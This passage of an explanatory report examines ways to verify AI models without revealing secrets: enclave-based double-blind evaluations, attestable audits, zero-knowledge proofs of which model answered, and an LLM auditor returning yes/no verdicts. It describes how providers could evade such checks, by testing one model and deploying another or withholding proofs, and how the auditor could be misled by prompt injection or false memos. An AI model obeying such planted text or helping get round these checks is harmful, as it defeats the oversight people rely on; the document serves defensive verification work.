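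The nonce, again a long random number, proves that the report is new. Without it, a dishonest cloud company could run the approved software on Monday, save the signed report, and show it to AVERI on Tuesday while running different software. The enclave's public key stops the company from forwarding a genuine report from one machine while AVERI's data goes to another.

The lowest layers, such as the code built into the processor, are closed, so no outsider can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues accept this because customers already rely on the same manufacturer to sign the report. They add that these layers are identical for every customer, so a cloud company cannot use them against a particular one.

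### Approving code that nobody may read

The chain protects a customer from a cloud company, but a double-blind test must also protect two customers of the same enclave from each other. Trask and colleagues begin with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them could start an enclave with a short public program that takes both balances, outputs the name of the richer one, deletes everything and shuts down. Both would read the program, check that the enclave is running it, and then send in their balances.

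This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. In a model test, each side brings its own code. Google's code would reveal how Gemini is built, and a tester's grading code may reveal what the tester is looking for. But if AVERI approves code it cannot read, that code might send every question to another Google computer, and the enclave would still attest that it was running the approved code.

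Even a secret program consists of ordinary small steps, and the proposed solution relies on this. How Google arranges the calculations in Gemini is secret, but multiplying two tables of numbers is a standard operation in public software libraries such as PyTorch. The two sides therefore agree on an allow-list of operations, which includes adding and multiplying tables but not opening a network connection. Google can black out parts of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only operations on the list. AVERI then reads the visible parts and receives signed confirmation that the tool has checked the rest. A tester can hide parts of its grading code in the same way.

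Even if an allow-list limits grading code to copying and adding numbers, the code could still write some of Gemini's weights into its "results". The parties therefore also have to agree on what leaves the enclave and who receives it. In AVERI's test, only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers.

PySyft manages the approvals. Either side can start the enclave and pay for it, and that side can then switch it off but has no other privilege. The two sides can exchange fake versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that fits the other's. They then upload the real material, and nothing runs until both have approved all the code. The software is still maturing. In June 2026 OSV's *PYSEC-2026-546* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, described a critical weakness in versions up to 0.9.5 that let a submitted program, once approved, run arbitrary commands on the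 server. The pilot used version 0.10.

### What AVERI had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues report that the pilot did not achieve the full design. Gemini's code uses some of Google's own functions in place of public ones, and replacing them all would have taken too much engineering work. As a result, AVERI could not inspect all of this code, and syft-restrict could not check all of it against the allow-list. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it.

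The reproducible builds were also missing. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the hashes customers should expect, and outsiders have validated the process for building the system. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can produce an identical file. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running the system Google had named, but could not rebuild that system from the source code to confirm what was in it.

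Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. In the full design, each party checks the manufacturer's signature itself, without having to trust a central service. Google also owned the computer. Trask and colleagues explain that enclaves protect customers who think the cloud company and the chip maker are unlikely to collude against them, but AVERI's cloud company was Google, whose model it was testing.

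The pilot protected the evaluator's questions well against accidental leaks, because they never passed in readable form through the ordinary systems that might store them for training. This is valuable because contracts are worst at preventing leaks of this kind. But Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) go too far when they write, in Google DeepMind's announcement *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." If Google had set out to read the questions, the uninspected code and the attestation services would have been obvious places to try.

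Google had little reason to cheat over an inexpensive model whose score nobody would publish. A regulator would need stronger evidence when testing whether a new model could help someone make biological weapons, if the model's launch depended on the result. Running the test on another company's cloud, as in the 2024 trial, would remove one conflict of interest, but Google would have to trust a competitor's machines with its weights. The test would still depend on the chips, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues list several kinds of attack that earlier enclaves were vulnerable to. The published evidence also comes mostly from the participants. Half of the technical report's thirty authors list Google as an affiliation, including Trask, who also lists OpenMined. AVERI took no payment for the work, according to MINT Research, but it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers.

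The extra computation does not seem to be a serious obstacle. Trask and colleagues put the enclave's overhead below 5 percent, a figure they take from NVIDIA's measurements rather than from the pilot. Legal agreements and code review were the main burden. In the 2024 project, too, the main burden had been agreeing on the code. Participants in both projects wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which lets people see that a connection is secure without studying certificates.

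Testing the largest models is a harder problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one H100 chip, but the largest models need many. The connections between the chips must also be encrypted, and the 2024 team warned that even the timing of messages between them could reveal something about a model's design.

Google accepted the arrangement voluntarily, and other developers may soon have a reason to do the same. From 2028, an Illinois law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits. Double-blind testing would let an auditor test a model without the developer revealing it. The auditor would still have to interpret the results with care, since MLCommons cautions that a good AILuminate result means only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe.

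### From the tested model to the one in use

Suppose the intelligence agency says its model refuses any search without a valid warrant. The agency's parliamentary committee could check this with a double-blind test. The committee would write 500 secret requests, some with expired warrants and some with warrants that name someone other than the person the request asks about. The agency would load its model into an enclave, and the committee would learn how often the model refused, but not how it worked. The agency could not train the model on the requests beforehand.

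The result would apply only to the model that the agency submitted. Google's pilot had the same limitation, because AVERI had no proof that the model in the enclave was the one Google's customers used. A developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a different one.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built at the University of Cambridge that closes this gap. An enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record in a transparency log. The record links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the test questions. When someone later wants to use the model, another enclave fetches that record, hashes the model it has received and stops if the hashes differ. Each answer comes with a signed receipt linking the user's question, the answer, the model and its test result.

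The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors because its enclaves did not support graphics chips. It produced fewer than two tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. The cost of 100,000 tokens rose from 12 cents to $5.80. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on graphics chips could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. Every answer would still have to be produced inside an enclave, which is a much larger commitment than running a single test there.

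With this system, the agency could not pass the test with one model and search citizens' messages with another. It could still give the approved model a new system prompt telling it to assume every search has a warrant, unless the hashes covered the system prompt too. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a related unsolved problem: how a regulator can make sure that filters and other safeguards stay attached to a model once it is in use.

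Even if the agency used the right model, system prompt and filters, an analyst could enter a false warrant number, and a model that had refused all 500 improper requests might accept it. The signed receipt would record the request, but it goes to the user, which here is the agency. The committee would have to persuade or compel the agency to hand over receipts containing the names it wants to keep secret.

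In this respect the simpler social media audits came closer to what the committee needs, because they examined records of what the systems had done. Beers and Toner suggest using the same set-up to study chatbot logs. If the committee used it to count warrantless searches, the agency would still choose which log to load and could refuse to run the program, as LinkedIn and Dailymotion could. It could also delete entries beforehand, and Beers and Toner say only that future versions might protect against this.

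## Proving which model gave an answer: Anthropic's FlashProve

Customers of an AI service usually can't tell which model answered them. A provider can save money by using a smaller model than the one the customer chose, as Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT*. Someone who breaks into the provider's servers can also change answers before they reach the customer. According to *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026), the text of an answer doesn't reliably show where it came from. The Cambridge prototype tied each answer to a model with a receipt from a secure enclave, so the customer had to trust the chip maker. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released FlashProve, which ties an answer to a model with a zero-knowledge proof. The customer can check the proof on an ordinary processor without needing the model's weights or having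 to trust the provider's hardware.

Anthropic built FlashProve with cryptographers at MIT, the Swiss university EPFL, and StarkWare, a company that sells proof systems for blockchains. The published tests used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rather than Claude. Maverick has 400 billion weights, and anyone can download it.

### From the weights to a proof

The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. This took about 39 minutes for Maverick, and the provider only has to do it once per model. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. At the speeds Anthropic measured, a single graphics chip would need almost five years to make that many proofs. Each customer downloads about 6.5 megabytes for the commitment.

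The provider then answers requests as normal. Afterwards, separate hardware reruns the model on a prompt and its answer, recording every step of the calculation. It uses this record to generate a proof that the committed weights, applied to the prompt by the agreed rules, lead to that answer. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer, and either accepts or rejects it. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a detailed Chinese article on the technical report, explains that the proof hides the weights and all the intermediate numbers. It does not hide the model's architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its layers. Maverick's architecture is public, but the developers of leading commercial models often keep theirs confidential.

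### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

A customer with an ordinary processor can check the work of a machine that costs as much as a car, because some calculations are much easier to check than to do. One of them is multiplying tables of numbers, which is most of the work in a language model. In the 1970s, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds described a simple way to check these multiplications.

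Take a tiny layer with four weights, W, and two tokens, each represented by a column of two numbers in X. With a semicolon between rows, let

W = [2 1; 3 4] and X = [1 5; 2 6].

The provider says that the product is Y = [4 16; 11 39]. The checker picks two random numbers, say r = (7, 3), and uses them to squash each table into a single column:

X × r = (1×7 + 5×3, 2×7 + 6×3) = (22, 32)

W × (22, 32) = (2×22 + 1×32, 3×22 + 4×32) = (76, 194)

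Y × r = (4×7 + 16×3, 11×7 + 39×3) = (76, 194)

The last two lines agree, so the checker accepts. If the provider had written 38 instead of 39, the last line would have ended in 191 and the checker would have detected the mismatch.

For tables this small, the check takes 12 multiplications, more than the 8 in the original calculation. But multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, and the check takes 3n². If n is 5,000, the original calculation takes 125 billion multiplications and the check takes 75 million.

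The provider must not know r in advance. A provider who knew it would be (7, 3) could replace the bottom row of Y with 14 and 32, and the false row would pass, because 14×7 + 32×3 is also 194. With r = (7, 4), the false row gives 226 and the true one 233. Proof systems do this arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime p, like the hours on a clock. For any false row, at most one in p of the possible choices of r will let it pass. FlashProve aims for 128-bit security, meaning a cheat should need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to get a false proof accepted.

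No customer is present to choose r when the provider makes the proof, so the provider derives r from a hash. It first commits to its results, including Y, then hashes those commitments and uses the output as r. Changing any number in Y would change r, so the provider has to fix Y before it can find out the random numbers used to check it.

The customer doesn't have W, so this check is not enough by itself. Proof systems of this kind use more random numbers to reduce the claim about a whole table of weights to a claim about one weighted sum of its entries. The provider states the sum and reveals a small random selection of entries from the committed weights, each with the hashes that link it to the root of a Merkle tree. A small selection is enough because the provider first encoded the weights with an error-correcting code, which spreads each weight over many entries. If the provider used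 different weights, their encoded form would differ from the committed one in a large share of entries, and a few hundred random checks would almost certainly find a mismatch. Extra random numbers mixed into the table keep the revealed entries from exposing the real weights.

Razzaq reports that Anthropic expects this construction to withstand quantum computers because it relies on hash functions. Such proofs also avoid a weakness of the surveillance ledger, whose keys were safe only if officials destroyed the random numbers used to make them. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, had already removed that step from an earlier system.

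The proof also has to cover the model's operations other than multiplication, such as rounding. To prove that 194 divided by 16 rounds down to 12, the provider supplies the remainder, 2. The proof then shows that 12×16 + 2 = 194 and that the remainder is between 0 and 15. Steps like this are trivial for a graphics chip but take a fair amount of computation to prove, which is partly why the overhead is so large.

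### Why a mixture of experts costs less

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which reduces the computation needed for a proof. Many of its layers contain 128 separate blocks of weights, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router picks one of these experts, which works alongside another expert that every token uses. As a result, only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights are used to process any one token.

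FlashProve's proof covers only the experts that ran. Covering all 400 billion weights would have taken more than twenty times as much work. The proof must also show that the router picked the right expert, because otherwise a provider could send every token to whichever expert it preferred. It does this without revealing which expert ran, since that would reveal information about the weights.

The same design keeps the hardware requirements fairly modest. The weights take up about 232 gigabytes, too much to fit in one H100's memory, so the software keeps them in the computer's main memory and feeds them to the chip a few layers at a time.

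### What the tests measured

Anthropic ran FlashProve on one H100 with 24 processor cores. A single request of 1,024 tokens took about 58 seconds to prove. A batch of 24 took about 223 seconds, or about 110 tokens per second. Batching took less time per request because the requests shared part of the work of checking the weights. Each proof was 18.78 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check with 24 processor threads. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a single thread needed only 21 seconds, so an ordinary laptop could probably check a proof.

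The figure of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the request, and nearly all of them belong to the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only the first token of output, so the chip proved one output token about every nine seconds. The team also tried proving every token of longer answers, and the chip proved about 39 answer tokens per second with no measurable slowdown. This is possible because a model has to write an answer one token at a time but can process all the tokens of a finished answer together in one pass.

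An earlier open-source system, VerInf, had also made a proof for Maverick. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that it was the only one to do so before FlashProve.

| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for making the proof | one NVIDIA DGX Spark, a desktop computer | one NVIDIA H100 and 24 processor cores |
| Tokens covered | 1,000 | 1,024 |
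| Time to make the proof | 14.3 hours | 58 seconds, or 223 seconds for 24 |
| Size of the proof | 93.6 gigabytes | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check it | 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |

The ratio of proving times exaggerates the progress, because the H100 is much faster than the DGX Spark and the two systems did not prove exactly the same task. Hardware can't explain the other rows, though. The file is smaller by a factor of 5,000, and a chip's speed doesn't affect file size. Both teams also checked their proofs on a similar number of processor cores.

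FlashProve still uses far more chip time than ordinary inference. The team compared it with vLLM, a popular program for running language models, on eight H100s. Proving a batch of 24 requests took about 72 times as much chip time as vLLM needed to process them, and about 94 times as much when vLLM was under the heaviest load tested. The vLLM times are for reading prompts, which is quick because vLLM processes all the tokens together. Writing answers takes more chip time per token, so the overhead would probably be lower for a chat service that writes long answers.

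### How the cost fell

Researchers were still benchmarking proofs on multi-layer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network, in January 2023, when a first version of *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2026) appeared. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed using such proofs to back up a developer's test results. The developer would prove that a secret model got the advertised score, so the public would not have to take the developer's word for it. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and fits in a single file, and FlashProve's proofs are of this kind.

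Language models were at first too big to prove this way. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checks that need less computation, lists how long proofs took at the time. One system from 2025 took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. zkLLM, from 2024, took 803 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion. *DiFR* also repeats an estimate from *TOPLOC* that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days to prove at zkLLM's speed. That estimate seems too high, because it assumes a new pass for every token, which a provider can avoid by waiting until the answer is finished before proving it.

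In August 2026 a start-up called Attestable announced another fast proving system, along with $20 million of investment. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* gives Attestable's early results as 53 tokens per second on one H100 for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights. This is about half of FlashProve's speed on Maverick, but Gemma is nearly twice the size of the part of Maverick that processes each token. Attestable allows up to 16,000 tokens per request.

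FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, for the prompt and answer combined. Many system prompts are longer than that. Someone who wants to know whether a model read a contract correctly, or wrote a particular program, would have to wait for a later version.

The proof also applies to a slightly different model from the one a provider would normally serve. Proof systems need whole numbers, so the team took a public version of Maverick with its weights compressed to four bits each and converted it to integer arithmetic. Commercial services mostly use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. When two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, the two versions may choose different ones, which would make an honest answer fail the check. A provider could avoid this by serving the integer version, but it would have to make sure customers were happy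 with the quality.

In the tests, the proof also showed that each token it checked was the model's top-scoring choice. Chat services usually pick at random among the most likely tokens so that their answers vary. Some tokens in a normal answer would fail this check unless the provider turned off the randomness or the proof also covered the random draw.

### Checking a sample

Most overseers don't need a proof for every answer. If a provider commits to all of its runs and then an outsider picks a few at random to check, the provider cannot know in advance which ones have to be right. Suppose that a fraction f of the runs are false, for example because a cheaper model did the work. One random check misses the fraud with probability 1 − f. If n checks are independent, all of them miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one false run is

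1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of runs are false and the outsider checks 300, the chance of finding at least one false run is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false runs and hardly at all on the total, so 300 checks give about the same chance even with ten million runs. If one run in a thousand is false, the outsider needs about 3,000 checks for a 95 percent chance.

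Proving only a sample of requests greatly reduces the computation FlashProve needs. Suppose a provider committed to all its requests, and someone else then chose 1 percent of them for it to prove. The provider would use a little less chip time on the proofs than on generating its answers. One H100 would take about 48 minutes to prove 300 requests.

The outsider could also rerun the sampled requests instead of using zero-knowledge proofs. Each check would then take about as much compute as the original answer, or less, since the answer already exists. But whoever reruns the requests needs the weights and the prompts, which the provider and the customer want to protect. Replay therefore requires either an inspector whom both sides trust or an enclave.

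Repeating a run exactly is also difficult. Thinking Machines Lab notes in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that commercial models can give different answers to the same question even when they are set to always choose the top-scoring token. A computer rounds after each addition, so the total depends slightly on the order in which a chip adds the numbers, and that order can change from one run to the next. An overseer therefore has to allow enough difference between runs to avoid accusing honest providers, but not so much that dishonest ones pass.

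### Fingerprints of a model's work

*TOPLOC* deals with the rounding problem by having the provider save small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations while the model writes an answer. It makes them with a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar results for similar numbers, whereas an ordinary hash would give a completely different string after the smallest rounding difference. Another company with the same weights can later run the finished answer through the model and compare fingerprints. The check tolerates small differences, but large ones suggest another model, another prompt or less precise arithmetic. In the paper's tests, the method caught every such change and raised no false alarms, even when the two sides used different chips.

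A provider could still fool those tests by letting a cheap model write the answer and then passing the finished text through the expensive model once to collect genuine fingerprints. This would save money because reading a text costs less than writing it. To catch this, the checker must also test whether the expensive model would have chosen those words. *DiFR* does this by having the two sides agree beforehand on the random numbers that settle each choice. The model could then usually have picked only one token each time, so the text itself becomes evidence.

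A customer who doesn't have the weights can only fingerprint the outputs. They could ask a few short questions hundreds of times, such as "Pick a number from 1 to 10", and compare the frequency of each answer with frequencies recorded from the genuine model. This costs almost nothing and needs no help from the provider. But a provider that recognises the questions can easily defeat the test by sending them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

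*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) suggests instead adding checks to services that already hide the customer's prompt with multiparty computation or homomorphic encryption. Those methods greatly slow a model down, so the checks' low overhead mainly benefits customers who would use these methods for privacy anyway.

Fingerprints and sampling are probably good enough for an ordinary customer worried about being overcharged. A company caught swapping models would lose business, so even a moderate risk of detection should deter it. FlashProve is better when a cheating provider would gain a lot from one false answer, or when nobody outside the provider is allowed to hold the weights.

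### Trust in the software

With FlashProve, the overseer has to trust complicated software instead of a chip maker. Claude helped build that software. Constantin reports that the team wrote machine-checked proofs of the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, because Claude's design choices can be hard to audit. These proofs cover completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

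The release includes two programs for checking a FlashProve proof. One, written in Lean, is slow, but the team proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The other, written in C++, is fast enough for daily use. The two agreed on every test proof, which suggests but does not prove that they always will. Pogorelec explains that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code are separate descriptions of the system, and that Anthropic does not promise that they match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

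The program that makes the proofs has no formal guarantee. This matters less to an overseer than to the provider, because a faulty proof-maker can't get a false statement past a sound checker. But the weights stay hidden only if the proof-maker adds its random numbers correctly, and a mistake there could leak information about the weights in every 19-megabyte proof. A company would want to be very sure of this code before using it on its best model. Research in 2026 has also found gaps between what cryptographic certificates for AI establish on paper and how the systems behave in practice.

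An overseer also needs to know which model the commitment represents. If a provider commits to a small, cheap model and sells it as its best one, every proof will still verify, because every answer came from the committed weights. For a public model such as Maverick, experts who have the weights can check that the commitment matches them. For a secret model, the commitment becomes informative when somebody tests the model behind it. If Google had attached proofs to the answers it gave AVERI in the double-blind pilot, and later to the answers it gave customers, all under the same commitment, AVERI and the customers would have known that the same weights produced both sets of answers.

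Proving which version of a model is running would also help developers detect insiders who tamper with their models. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gives this as one reason the topic got considerable attention at the workshop. Anthropic had publicly promised a prototype before FlashProve came out. However, the proof comes after the answer, so tampering is detected late. A customer might run a malicious program from a hacked server before finding out that the proof is missing, and late detection cannot undo the leak of a secret in an answer.

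### Which searches have a proof

Computing time would not be an obstacle for the intelligence agency. Proofs for 10,000 searches a year would take one H100 about 26 hours, and the committee could check them all in two days. But while FlashProve hides the model's weights from the person checking a proof, that person needs to see the prompt and the answer. To check search 212, the committee would have to read the request about J. Novak and the messages that the model found. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle hide these as well, while showing that the hidden prompt matches a commitment in the agency's log and begins with the approved system prompt. Someone would have to build that version and fit Novak's messages within 1,024 tokens.

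The committee would then know that the approved model, with the approved instructions, had handled every search that came with a proof, but not whether any of those searches was lawful. The model's calculations are the same whether or not a judge signed a warrant, so a correct answer to an illegal request gets a valid proof. The warrant needs its own proof, like the one in the surveillance ledger.

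FlashProve could be more useful to a court. If prosecutors presented an AI-written summary of Novak's messages, the judge could check that this model had written it from those messages and that nobody had edited it afterwards. The judge may be allowed to read both the summary and the messages, so only the weights would have to stay hidden.

None of this helps detect searches for which nobody made a proof. The agency could run a second copy of the model without proving its searches, so the number of proofs is only a minimum for the number of searches. The same weakness affects one of the uses Anthropic suggests. Before releasing a software update, a company could prove that a strong model had spent at least a million tokens looking for security holes in it without finding any. At FlashProve's speed, that proof would take about two and a half hours. But the company could have run the search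 five times, found a hole in the fifth run and published proofs of only the other four. Similarly, a regulator who receives proofs that a data centre was answering customers' requests can't conclude that none of its chips were training a new model.

Sampling doesn't solve this either, because the outsider can sample only the runs that the provider has committed to. Even if the provider commits to every run, sampling is a poor way to find rare violations. If one of the agency's 10,000 searches had no warrant, 300 random checks would have a 3 percent chance of finding it, and the committee would have to check 9,500 to be 95 percent sure of finding it.

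## An AI auditor that sees everything and answers only yes or no

The committee could check all 10,000 searches if it had a fast reader that could not repeat what it read. Such a reader could also answer questions that nobody knows how to write as equations. Checking a warrant number only requires looking for a match, but judging whether an analyst was looking for dirt on an opposition politician requires understanding what his requests meant. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capable AI model could do this job. Like a human intermediary, the model would have access to both sides' secrets, but engineers could restrict what goes in and out and erase its memory afterwards.

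In April 2026 Antony Rowstron of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British research funder, described a system of this kind called Agentic Witnessing. In Rowstron's example, reviewers want to check that the code behind a scientific paper does what the paper describes, but a company may not want to show them the code.

### How an audit runs

The system uses three programs: a prover, a verifier and an auditor. The prover belongs to the owner of the private files, here the intelligence agency, and the verifier to the party that wants to check them, here the committee. The auditor, a program that uses a language model, runs in an enclave. Both sides can read the auditor's source code beforehand and use remote attestation to confirm that the enclave is running it.

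1. The agency sets the limits, for example 40 questions per session and 50 requests to its files per question. The auditor enforces them.

2. The agency hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. The auditor hashes each file it later receives and stops the audit if the result differs from the list, so the agency cannot swap files halfway through.

3. The committee's verifier breaks a broad question into small ones, choosing each in the light of the previous answer.

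4. To answer a question, the auditor lists, searches and reads the agency's files.

5. The auditor returns "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", without reasons. A simple filter blocks everything else, so a question that tricks the model into quoting a file gets the committee nothing.

6. The agency countersigns the answer, and the committee receives a signed certificate. Both sides also receive a full record with the auditor's reasoning, but only the agency can decrypt it.

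Both sides keep a running hash of every request and reply, much as an enclave's chip does for each layer of software. The hash starts from the signed file list, and changing any reply afterwards would change every later hash. Rowstron used two verification tools to check a mathematical model of the protocol, and confirmed that the agency cannot obtain an accepted verdict if the record omits anything the auditor read.

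### Tests on published code

Rowstron tried the system on the code of 21 published computer science papers, treating the code as private. The verifier had to find out whether the code implemented the paper, whether there was good evidence that it had produced the paper's results, whether it was complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Each audit covered all five points using 23 to 54 small questions and took 20 to 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model.

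On the two questions that compared code with paper, 37 of 42 verdicts were "yes", as one would expect for published work. Rowstron checked the other five and thought they were correct. For example, one codebase lacked the operating system changes its paper relied on. When Rowstron gave the auditor the wrong paper, all 42 verdicts were "no". That is an easy test, because a paper about video streaming has little in common with the code for a database. The auditor also caught a subtler mismatch when Rowstron ran it on his own project. His draft described a limit on the number of questions, but he had not yet programmed that limit.

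The other three questions were only about the code, so giving the verifier the wrong paper should not have affected them. Yet 18 of the 63 verdicts on them (29 percent) changed. Rowstron describes this as less than 20 percent, which is true only if the total includes the two questions about the paper. He considers the changed verdicts borderline, and some probably were, since "production quality" is partly a matter of taste. But eight of the changes were about whether the cryptography was correct.

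A second AI tool with full access to the code disagreed with 11 of the 105 original verdicts. In four of these cases, the auditor had reported cryptographic faults that the second tool could not find. In another, the auditor had judged a codebase complete although its source files were empty shells. The second tool used the same family of models as the auditor and could see its verdicts, so it may have repeated some of the auditor's errors.

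These tests did not show that the system protects private files. Rowstron's computer had no enclave, so he simulated one and its attestation. The auditor also sent the files it read over the internet to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, because models small enough to run inside the auditor's own enclave were less capable. The attestation covers the program that sends the requests, but both sides have to trust Google to protect the files and run the right model. Rowstron expected providers to offer their best models in enclaves soon, and four months later the double-blind pilot took a step in that direction with a small commercial model.

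A blog post, *Auditor in a box: tools for third party auditing*, describes a prototype that runs an openly available model in a real enclave. The two parties sign a plan containing the exact instructions for the model and the permitted outputs. The prototype is only a demonstration, and anyone can log in as both parties and see their data.

### How much twenty answers give away

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. Twenty answers have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, enough to pick out one person among about a million. The committee could identify the person in search 212 without asking for a name, by asking whether the surname comes before M in the alphabet and then halving the remaining list with each further question. In a country of 60 million people, this would take 26 questions.

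Rowstron's auditor has four possible answers, so each answer reveals at most 2 bits (log₂ 4), and 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits. This limit protects long random secrets, since someone who learned 80 bits of a 256-bit key would still have 2¹⁷⁶ possibilities to try. But 80 bits is far more than enough to reveal Novak's name. The limit also applies to each session separately, so four sessions could reveal 320 bits, more than the whole key. A much tighter limit would hinder honest audits, since auditing seven of the 21 codebases already took more than 40 questions.

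The time an answer takes can also reveal information. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but he did not build this. At 20 minutes each, forty questions would take more than 13 hours.

These figures are maximums, and a predictable answer reveals much less. If the committee is already 99 percent sure that the answer will be "yes", it learns on average

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

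Twenty such answers reveal about 1.6 bits in total, so an agency that obeys the rules gives away little when the committee asks whether its searches stayed within their warrants. But a single answer to the question about the alphabet can reveal a full bit. A limit on the number of questions counts both kinds equally, so somebody has to review the content of the questions.

Rowstron suggests the prover could approve each question before the auditor answers it. But the agency could then refuse awkward questions, as the social media companies could in the PySyft audits. A court would be a better judge of which questions are fair. It could approve a list in advance, although the verifier would then be less able to follow up on a surprising answer.

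Longer answers would be more useful but harder to control. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system in which a model in an enclave answers in ordinary sentences. Such a model can leak private text by repeating or paraphrasing it. Duddu and He trained their model to resist repeating it, and added a monitor that rewrites any answer that still leaks private information. They measured negligible leakage, but a test result gives weaker assurance than a fixed limit of 20 bits.

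### How often all twenty answers are right

Suppose the auditor answers each of twenty questions correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that all twenty answers are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so nearly two audits in three would contain a mistake. For a 95 percent chance of a perfect audit, each answer would have to be right about 99.7 percent of the time.

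The auditor could compute each answer three times inside the enclave and release only the majority result, which would reveal no more than a single answer does. If the errors were independent, accuracy would rise from 95 to 99.3 percent, and the chance that all twenty answers are correct would rise to 86 percent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a model that misreads a file once may misread it the same way again.

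The changed verdicts give a rough upper limit on the accuracy of verdicts about the code alone. If each question has one correct answer and two runs disagree about the same code, at least one run is wrong. At least 18 of the 126 verdicts were therefore wrong, so at most 86 percent were correct. Each verdict sums up several small answers, and Rowstron did not measure their accuracy, which could be higher or lower. Newer models would probably do better.

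Errors matter more when violations are rare. If ten of the agency's 10,000 searches broke the rules and the auditor judged each search separately with 95 percent accuracy, it would flag nine or ten of the bad searches and about 500 lawful ones. If the committee asked only whether the auditor had flagged any search, the answer would almost certainly be "yes", even if the agency had never broken a rule.

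*Auditor in a box* proposes an appeals process for false alarms. The flagged party can correct an error in the data or suggest a further question whose answer would clear it, and the model judges the appeal inside the enclave. For example, a flagged reference to a public figure might turn out to be the internal name of a product. Handling 500 appeals would take much less work than having people read 10,000 searches. Most of the simple questions in Rowstron's tests took under 50 seconds, and at that speed one auditor could go through all 10,000 searches in less than six days.

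### Material written for the auditor

The agency supplies everything the auditor reads and can tailor it to the auditor. Language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in a document they are only supposed to examine, a weakness known as prompt injection. The agency could also mislead the auditor without hidden instructions. If an official memo described the surveillance of a politician as a counter-terrorism case, the auditor might accept that description, as a human inspector might. The attestation would correctly show that the approved auditor had read the approved files and found nothing wrong, even if the auditor's judgement was unsound.

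Rowstron accepts that shielding the auditor from hostile text would weaken the audit, so he relies on deterrence. An agency that wanted to manipulate the auditor would have to plant the text before the audit begins, and anything the auditor reads becomes part of a record that the agency has signed. The verifier can also ask whether the files contain signs of manipulation, although an auditor that has already been manipulated may not notice them.

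The deterrent is weak because only the agency can decrypt the full record. A court could order the agency to decrypt it, but nobody has a reason to request that order if the auditor reports no violation. Letting a court open a few records at random would strengthen the deterrent.

If the model is openly available, the agency can also practise on its own copy until it finds text that manipulates the model. *Auditor in a box* suggests having the enclave pick one of several models at random, and letting each side add a manipulation detector that the other cannot inspect. These measures should help against hidden instructions, but a false memo could still fool every model.

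The agency could also leave files off the list. The auditor might notice if another file mentioned the missing one, but otherwise it would have no way of knowing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a partial remedy for software, in which a language model inspects secret code inside an enclave and the attestation ties its verdict to the code's hash. A customer can later compare that hash with the hash of the program actually running. This doesn't work for a log of past searches, because there is no running copy to compare it with. *Auditor in a box* relies on a human auditor with wide access who returns regularly to look for activity that bypasses the automated checks. This approach still needs a trusted intermediary, though one who has less to read.

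### Grant applications and public decisions

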